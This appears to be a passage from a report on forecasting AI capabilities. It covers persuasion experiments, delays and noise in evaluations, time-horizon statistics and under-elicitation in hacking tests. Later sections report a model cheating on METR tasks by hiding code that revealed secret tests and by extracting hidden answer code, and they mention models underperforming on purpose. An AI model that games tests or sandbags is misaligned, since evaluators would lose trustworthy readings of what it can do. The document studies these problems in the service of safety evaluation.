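For persuasion, the practical results are much clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table compares the change in their ratings with that of people who had an unrelated chat.

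| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by about 21p per person, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7p.

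Most of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. AI research scores do not measure this advantage, and models probably had it before they were much good at research, since one of the AI persuaders was GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

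AI's persuasive effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. The danger therefore depends partly on how often people talk to persuasive AI, which no test of a model's ability can measure.

### Capability, training and instructions

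AISI finds that persuasiveness rises with the computing power used to train a model, even among open models that all received the same further training. But further training aimed at persuasion increased persuasiveness more than scale did, enough for some small open models to rival much larger ones. AISI expects future gains to come mainly from such training. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly reports that, in experiments from 2025, supplying more facts mattered more than model size or personalised messages. This fits the narrow view's claim that each field needs its own data, although persuasion seems to need only a modest amount.

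A strong academic result did not make Grok 4 especially persuasive. Its developer reported in 2025 that it scored 50.7% on a hard test of expert knowledge, twice the score of OpenAI's o3. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four leading models a few months later, in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who supported its side by 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 raised it by 11.8.

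When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5 to rely on information, its persuasive effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0, a drop larger than the gap between the best and worst models. The same instruction seemed to help Claude. These results complicate the finding that more facts persuade better. They also mean a forecaster would need to know how people will use a model as well as how capable it is.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, looked directly at whether persuasion follows general capability. They ran nine automated persuasion tests on 15 models, mostly with another model playing the person to be persuaded. For capability they used a test of knowledge and reasoning and a test of following instructions. These are the rank correlations for some of the eight persuasion tests that gave reliable results:

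| What the model had to do | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Change an opinion by argument | 0.90 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Get someone to say a codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
| Trick someone into donating money | −0.04 |
| Convince someone of a false claim | −0.57 |

The figure is negative mostly because more capable models more often declined to argue for something false. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64% of its answers. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A capable model may therefore look harmless on such a test but become dangerous if someone removes its tendency to decline.

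The persuasion tests also produced different rankings of the models, with an average correlation of 0.25 across all 15 models and zero across the five frontier models. A forecaster would therefore first have to decide which kind of persuasion to predict.

### A test for persuasion

No published study appears to use AI research scores to predict persuasiveness either. The smallest study that could test this would build on the work of Dementaviciute and colleagues, who plan to release their code. Researchers could run that study's 15 models on AI research tasks and check whether the scores predict persuasion better than release date and general capability do. With 15 models, the correlation after removing the time trend would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Some tasks would need to be easy, because ten of the models are fairly small and might all score near zero on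 a benchmark like RE-Bench. Researchers should also score refusals separately so that they are not mistaken for inability.

Simulated listeners may not react the way people do, so a positive result would need checking with human participants. Chen and colleagues used about 6,000 people to compare four models. At that rate, comparing 14 models would take roughly 20,000 people, about as many as took part in their two experiments combined.

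## How delay and noise shorten the warning

Even if AI research ability rises before some danger does, people can use that lead only after someone has tested the models, published the results and collected enough of them to tell a real change from luck. The models keep improving while this work is being done.

### Four kinds of delay

Companies use new models internally before releasing them. METR's November assessment of Anthropic covered several unreleased models, and Mowshowitz notes that including the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration factor from about 1.7 to about 1.9. People who followed only the public models got a lower estimate.

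A constant period of internal use delays when a speed-up appears in public models but doesn't change its apparent size. If every model is used internally for three months before release, the public record runs three months late but shows the correct rate of progress. If a company instead lengthens the period from one month to four over a year, its public models cover only nine months of progress in those twelve, so progress looks 25% slower than it is. A company might lengthen the period because its models were becoming more dangerous.

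Testing takes days to months. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, and used five tasks. Its assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. METR also warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may publish a model's time horizon some time after release or skip the model.

Publication adds further delay. The delay was only a week for the Anthropic assessment, but METR's review of the company's February risk report came out in May, after Anthropic had announced a stronger model. Companies may also influence what testers publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary that METR (2026) wrote of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit the one on Opus 5.5. Companies' own statements can be late too. Anthropic privately judged a doubling plausible in August, but Cotra reports that in the first week of November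 the company still stated in its S-1 only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

Confirming a change of pace usually takes longest. At Anthropic the change became visible after six months. An earlier acceleration, across the industry, took longer to detect. Ho and colleagues date it to about April 2024 but found it in data that ran to November 2025, partly because nobody had built their method sooner. Kwa and colleagues first suggested a speed-up in time horizons in March 2025, which was still 11 months after the acceleration began.

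These delays partly overlap, because evaluators can test one model while they wait for the next. But the last model needed to confirm a change still has to be tested and its results published.

### Why the slope of an index looks backward

As with Mythos Preview, a model's index score reflects the work that went into building it, not what it will contribute once staff start using it. In its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR considered separately whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The slope of an index helps to answer only the second question.

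Suppose a company's staff start using model A in January. It doubles the pace of their work on model B, which they finish in July. No score changes between January and July, even though the work is already going twice as fast. Model B's score is the first to reflect A's help, and a single high score could be luck. By the time B is scored, staff are using it, and its help will not affect any score until they finish the next model.

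More frequent releases shorten the wait, but they also spread the change over several models. Most of the ability of a model that the company finishes in March would come from work done before January, so A's help would raise the scores gradually. A gradual rise is harder to tell from noise than a sudden one.

Task tests and uplift studies are worth continuing despite their faults, because they measure what the newest model can do for researchers now. Evaluators can run them before that model has helped to build anything.

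### METR's update of November 2026

Measuring time horizons requires long enough tasks, and METR has repeatedly needed longer ones as models improved. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1, a January revision, increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which according to METR (2026) gave significantly tighter intervals for recent models. By November, METR needed longer tasks again.

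On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. That figure and the 27-hour horizon of the best public models come from tasks with checkable answers.

METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on some of these. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

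A result of zero useful designs is informative about today's models but is a poor early warning. Models could get much better at designing evaluations without producing one that METR's staff would use, and the score would stay at zero. Marking the designs on a scale would show some of that progress, but it would take more staff time and markers would disagree more.

### How far to trust the horizons

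METR published its own robustness checks with the update. Nine days later, an outside analyst examined one of the method's weak points, its figures for how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. This ignores failed attempts, the uncertainty in an average of only a few people, and the uncertainty in METR's estimates for tasks that nobody completed.

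Allowing for these problems changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the current rate.

A warning based on the rate of growth is safer than one based on a fixed level. If a government decided to act when horizons reached 40 hours, it might act four months early or late just because of who had attempted the tasks. The rate would also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the human times for those tasks would be too short and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error without more data from METR.

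Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots of how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, particularly as METR adds longer tasks. His estimates, which allow that relationship to be curved, predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

Longer tasks are also expensive, and the cost rises with the horizon. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first productivity trial. At that rate, one person's attempt at a 27-hour task costs about $4,000, and three attempts at each of 30 such tasks cost more than $360,000.

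Faster progress also makes tests obsolete sooner. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 30-hour horizon takes about five doublings. At seven months per doubling, the rate METR first reported, a set of tasks running up to 30 hours would last almost three years. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would last about a year and a half, and its results would become unreliable well before then.

### What saturation does to the error

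To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. The top of that range is about 2.7 doublings above the bottom. At four months per doubling, roughly the rate at the time, the interval covers almost 11 months of progress. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 15 months, and it contains the whole of the interval for Mythos Preview. (Comparisons between the two models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because they attempted many of the same tasks and so share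 some of the error.)

A simplified case shows where the error comes from. Suppose that all 31 of METR's long tasks took people 16 hours, and that success falls off with length as it did in the original data. These are the numbers of tasks that models with different horizons should complete:

| Model's true horizon | Tasks completed, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 15 or 16 |
| 32 hours | 20 |
| 64 hours | 24 |
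| 128 hours | 27 |

Luck alone will often move a score by two or three tasks. That equals more than half a doubling of the time horizon for a model with a 16-hour horizon, and about a full doubling for one with a 64-hour horizon, because each further doubling adds fewer successes. The test would still show that the 64-hour model is very capable, but it could barely show whether progress to the next model had continued at the old pace or at twice that pace.

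Cheating also makes horizon estimates less reliable. METR began to measure a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR identified and counted the model's cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. If a model completes 20 of the 31 tasks in the example but cheats on five of those 20, counting the five as failures cuts its estimated horizon roughly in half.

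Weak testing can also lower a reading, which the next section takes up.

A benchmark score can rise faster even when progress has not sped up. According to *General capability*, a score of zero seldom means complete inability and a full score seldom means mastery. Between those extremes, scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. A model whose underlying ability grows in equal steps might score 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, which looks like acceleration, and then 73%, 88% and 95%, which looks like a slowdown. The ECI corrects for much of this, but it still needs some benchmarks that the best models have not saturated.

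### How long a doubling takes to show

To see how long it takes to confirm a change of pace, suppose that a company's index rises 15 points a year and then the pace suddenly doubles to 30, which is close to what happened to Anthropic's own index. The company finishes a model every two months, starting on the day of the change. Each score is typically 3 points above or below the trend, partly because of measurement error and partly because some models turn out better than others.

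An analyst who fits a straight line to the new scores will not get exactly 30. The standard error is the typical size of the miss:

standard error of slope = noise / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here *t* is the date of each model in years and *t̄* is their average date. Four models finished over six months are 0.25, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.25 years from their average date. The squares of these distances add up to 0.139, whose square root is 0.373. Dividing 3 by 0.373 gives a standard error of 8 points a year. The real change is 15 points a year, which is only 1.9 times the standard error.

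| Models | Months since the change | Standard error, points a year | Size of the change, in standard errors | Progress since the change, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 20 |

With four models, it is reasonable to suspect that the pace of progress has doubled, but by then the company has made as much progress as would have taken a full year at the old pace. The doubling is nearly certain with six models, after progress that would have taken 20 months.

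Finishing models more often helps only a little. Seven models in six months, instead of four, would raise the figure from 1.9 standard errors to 2.2. Waiting helps more because it spreads the models out in time, and a trend is easier to measure over a longer period.

The formula also assumes that the errors are random and that the pace changed only once. A single jump breaks these assumptions. If the company's pace stayed at 15 points a year but one discovery lifted the third and fourth models by 6 points each, the fitted slope would be about 29, as if the pace had doubled. Only later models could show which had happened. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's chart of Anthropic's index and finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. That would still be a lasting acceleration, but smaller than METR's central estimate.

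### Epoch AI's simulations

Ho and colleagues detected a change much sooner when they tested whether their index could reveal an acceleration. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, doubled the pace of progress at a chosen date and calculated the models' scores. They then fitted two joined lines to the best models, letting the computer choose where the lines met. They counted a detection when the later line was steep enough compared with the earlier one. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two or three months.

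The difference comes mostly from the data. The paper's example has 600 models over ten years, or about one every six days, and noise worth one to two months of progress. The example above has one model every two months and noise worth 2.4 months. Epoch AI's result therefore applies to someone watching the whole industry, and is of little use for estimating how soon anyone could detect a speed-up at one company.

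Noise affected detection time most in the simulations. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference. A quadrupling took almost as long to detect as a doubling.

The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. One likely reason is that the method uses the scores themselves to choose the date of the change, so it can start the second line where a few models scored well by chance.

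Suppose an analyst runs the method 100 times, progress has really doubled in 20 of those cases, and the method detects all 20. It will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 cases, so only about 40% of its alarms will be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate.

Epoch AI presents the method as a possible early warning signal, but adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than the sudden change in the simulations. That would slow detection a lot. For the company whose index rises 15 points a year, a sudden doubling of that pace would put the index 7.5 points above its old trend after six months. If the pace instead climbed steadily to double over a year, the index would be less than 2 points above trend after six months, which is smaller than the noise in a single score.

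### Where to set the trigger

Anyone using such a measurement has to decide in advance how steep a slope should count as a warning. A low trigger catches more real accelerations but also raises more false alarms. These are the chances for the company in the example, assuming that the old pace is known exactly:

| Trigger | 4 models: catches a real doubling | 4 models: false alarm | 6 models: catches a real doubling | 6 models: false alarm |
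|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old pace | 92% | 32% | 99.6% | 19% |
| 1.5 times | 82% | 18% | 96% | 4% |
| 2 times | 50% | 3% | 50% | Under 0.1% |

A trigger set at a doubling will miss a true doubling about half the time, because the estimate will fall below the true value that often no matter how much data is collected. On real data, Epoch AI's method found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in 2024, which would not have counted as a detection because the trigger was 2. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the estimate fell to about 1.7. Yet Epoch AI later found that several measures had clearly accelerated around the same time.

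Anthropic's policy avoids some of this problem by also counting an expected doubling, provided that the company is willing to act on the expectation.

The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with each check. A company that set the trigger at 1.5 and checked each new group of four models would make three checks in two years. Even if its pace never changed, it would have a 44% chance of at least one false alarm.

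A second measurement can reduce false alarms. If the two measurements have independent errors and the company acts only when both pass the 1.5 trigger, the chance of a false alarm at each check drops to 3%, and the company still catches 68% of real doublings. A single measurement with a trigger of 2 has the same false alarm rate but catches only half of them. The errors of two AI research measurements are rarely independent, because the measurements often share benchmarks and always share models. An uplift study and an index would probably come closer to independence than two indices.

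Waiting for more data is the other way to reduce false alarms, but it leaves less time to respond, especially when progress accelerates. Suppose that a dangerous ability is 18 months away when the company's pace doubles. At the new pace, it arrives in nine months. The six models needed to confirm the change are available only after ten months, a month too late. After six months, the company has four models. If it needs another month to test the last one and publish the result, a trigger of 1.5 gives it two months' notice, with an 82% chance of catching the change and an 18% chance of a false alarm if there was none. That rate of false alarms is tolerable if an alarm leads to a round of direct tests for hacking and biology, but it would be much harder to accept if every alarm stopped development.

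## How under-elicitation makes readings too low

An evaluator who gives a model too little computing power, poor tools or too few attempts will record failures on tasks the model could have completed. This problem, called under-elicitation, nearly always makes scores too low, whereas luck is about as likely to make them too high as too low. Testing more models therefore does not average out the errors from under-elicitation.

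### What a score depends on

Evaluators measure the text that a model reads and writes during a task in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they usually stop the model at a fixed number. A model that would have finished after 3 million tokens fails if the limit is 2.5 million. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits on five benchmarks for six models:

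| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | New limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

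Higher token limits helped little on software tasks, partly because the usual limits were already high. That does not explain the result on HealthBench, where a limit more than 600 times as high made almost no difference. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

Extra attempts raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it was not. Someone attacking a computer system usually finds out immediately whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test that allows only one attempt, with no feedback, is unrealistically hard.

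Tools can matter just as much. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold but less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Codex test used a slightly different set of tasks, but METR suspects the developer's own tool did worse because it suits a different style of work.

Prompts affect the reading too. METR (2026) believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, and when a model cheats on a task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done the task honestly. METR calculated three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and trusts none of them: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

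Further training can also bring out an ability, as it did in AISI's persuasion experiments. No outside evaluator can try every combination of budget, tools, prompts and training. Unless the model cheated or had already seen the answers, its score is therefore a lower bound on what it can do.

### Larger budgets for hacking tests

Increasing the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens per task raised GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours in Lyptus Research's tests. The Decoder reports that the researchers took this result as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress.

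Some of the increase may have come from retries. According to an unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. A model that solves a task half the time will solve it 75% of the time if it gets one retry after a failure, even with no extra tokens. Re-running the failures at 2 million tokens as well would have separated the effect of retrying from the effect of extra tokens.

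AISI found a larger gap in its hacking tests. It had limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time, and it acknowledged that this limit and its simple scaffold understated what the newest models could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the limit was raised to 50 million tokens, the frontier time horizon at 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is shaky because the longest task in the suite, when AISI described it this spring, would take a person 12 hours.

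A fixed token limit holds back strong models most because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A weak model would fail the long tasks anyway, so the limit barely lowers its score. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens, 12 times AISI's old limit.

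The old token limits were reasonable when evaluators chose them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, explains that earlier models tended to get stuck, so more tokens mostly added cost. From November 2025, new models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, so the same test with the old limits missed much more of their capability.

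### Turning the gap into months

The earlier formula for a lead between two fields also gives the delay caused by understating a horizon. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the measured horizon and the horizon with full effort. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the ratio of the two horizons is 10.5 / 3.1, or about 3.4. That is 1.8 doublings, or about eight months if horizons double every 4.5 months. Because the delay depends on the doubling time, the table also uses 3.6 months, the software rate from Kinniment and colleagues, and 5.7 months, Lyptus's rate for hacking.

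| Test | Understatement | Doublings | Gap at 3.6 months | Gap at 4.5 months | Gap at 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.4× | 1.8 | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| AISI, frontier models | 7× | 2.8 | 10 months | 13 months | 16 months |

A government that planned to act when hacking horizons reached 10 hours would therefore act most of a year late if it relied on the low-budget tests. Even the two larger budgets may fall short of full effort, so the true delays could be longer.

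### When the gap changes

A constant gap does no harm to a warning based on the pace of progress. If every measured horizon is a quarter of the true one, the measured horizons still double on schedule. A growing gap does distort the pace. Suppose that true horizons double every four months:

| Month | True horizon | Measured, constant fourfold gap | Measured, growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 0.5 hours | 1 hour (2× gap) |
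| 4 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1.4 hours (2.8× gap) |
| 8 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours (4× gap) |
| 12 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 2.8 hours (5.7× gap) |

In the last column, horizons seem to double every eight months, half the true pace. If the evaluator then lifts the limit in month 12, the reading jumps from 2 hours to 16 hours in four months. This looks like a dramatic acceleration even though the models have been improving at a steady rate throughout.

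The gap AISI measured between low and high token budgets was growing. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the low-budget horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the high-budget one doubles about every 2.9. The delay is then longer at longer horizons. The low-budget horizon would have reached 2 hours about eight months after the high-budget one, and 14 hours about 13 months after it.

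A gap that grows steadily harms predictive validity less than one that varies from model to model. If analysts measure horizons in doublings, the forecast's term for the date absorbs any gap that is constant or grows steadily. But if one model gets a good scaffold on both kinds of test and the next gets a poor one on both, research and hacking scores will rise and fall together, and the abilities will look more closely linked than they are. If scaffold quality varies on only one kind of test, they will look less closely linked than they are.

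### The gap on AI research tasks

Extra tokens seem to help less on AI research tasks, though there is less evidence for this. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents that try to improve another model through further training. An agent that could draw on experience used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the basic type. On two easier goals, each extra point took 3.7 million tokens for school arithmetic and 0.9 million for short programming problems, and most of the gains came early. On competition mathematics, performance soon stopped improving. The agent spent the extra tokens refining its initial strategy when it needed a better one.

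METR found something similar when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a mix of software and AI research tasks. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, but the model improved only modestly beyond 5 million. That result may be out of date, because the model came out just as newer models were starting to benefit from large budgets on hacking tasks. No published study appears to report a 2026 model's AI research horizon at both a small and a large budget, as Lyptus and AISI did for hacking.

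### How uneven testing creates a false lead

Suppose a model is equally good at AI research and hacking, with a horizon of 10 hours for each. Because research makes money, its developer has spent months finding the best way to use the model for research, and measures the full 10 hours. The hacking test uses a basic scaffold and a small budget, and gives 3 hours. Research therefore seems to be about eight months ahead of hacking, and a government that trusts this lead will think it has eight months to prepare for hacking ability that already exists.

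The incentive is real, and companies also have far more computing power to spend on their own use of a model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure of 10,000 times as much as the public uses. By contrast, some tests show signs of light elicitation. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, which tested GPT-5.2-Codex's hacking ability, notes that finding the model's upper limit might take other scaffolds and elicitation methods. The novices in the biology trial used ordinary chat products.

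The clearest examples of uneven testing come from outside evaluators, who did not stand to profit from it. METR allowed 32 million tokens for software and AI research tasks, while Lyptus and AISI began with 2 to 2.5 million for hacking. If a larger budget raised Claude Opus 4.6's hacking horizon as much as it raised GPT-5.3 Codex's, software's apparent lead over hacking for Claude Opus 4.6 would shrink from nine months to about one. Budgets for research tests are still growing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) allows 100 million tokens per task for a set of open-ended problems that includes machine learning research. AISI now allows the same amount for its simulated network attacks, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in performance as budgets grew.

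Extra tokens raise scores more in some fields than in others, so giving every test the same token budget would not solve the problem. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds this difference even within computer security. Success on Cybench, a benchmark of attacks, rose with the budget, but extra tokens brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defence. Applying the same low limit to both would understate models' skill at attack relative to defence. A fairer method is to raise each test's budget until its score stops improving, and then compare the fields.

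### How evaluators respond

AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets and reports the full curve of performance against budget. It is also trying to find the smallest budget beyond which more tokens don't let a model complete harder tasks, and to forecast high-budget results from low-budget runs.

For most current tasks, money is not a serious obstacle. In AISI's study with Irregular, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,600 at that average. But a week-long task may need a billion tokens or more, and a single attempt would cost roughly $1,000 at the rate of the most expensive runs.

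Evaluators can also ask the developer what they have missed. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and it reports in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. METR's Lucas Sato explained that the public report left out details and the exact wording of the checklist, and that these omissions did not affect the conclusions.

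METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify any of this. The exchange was still useful, because a week into the two-week evaluation OpenAI warned METR of a bug that might have affected the results, and METR collected new ones.

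These assurances mainly protect against a large, known omission. A technique that doubled the model's horizon might not count as drastic, yet it would equal four or five months of progress. OpenAI could also only share techniques it had tried, and a company has more reason to look for ways to speed up research than for ways to make its model better at biology or persuasion. METR's evaluation did not cover the dangers from those abilities anyway.

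METR also added a margin for error. It assumed that OpenAI might have had a similar model two months before release, used the fast end of the plausible growth rates, and forecast a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The forecast covered only OpenAI, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR set its final limit at 20 hours, which left a larger margin.

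METR had better access by June 2026, when OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex and updated answers to its questions. METR still could not get a reliable time horizon because the model cheated. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

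Models may also recognise tests or underperform on purpose. AISI has found that some models can underperform on purpose when prompted to. METR found no sign of this in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but could not rule it out.

Evaluators who work inside a company avoid some of these difficulties. At Anthropic, METR could use the company's own results and did not have to find the best set-up for each model itself. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, proposes analysing how much AI automation speeds up progress inside companies, and whether their agents could get away with serious harm. Such access should give much better readings of AI research ability. But unless tests for biology, hacking and persuasion improve as well, AI research ability will look further ahead of abilities in those areas than it is.
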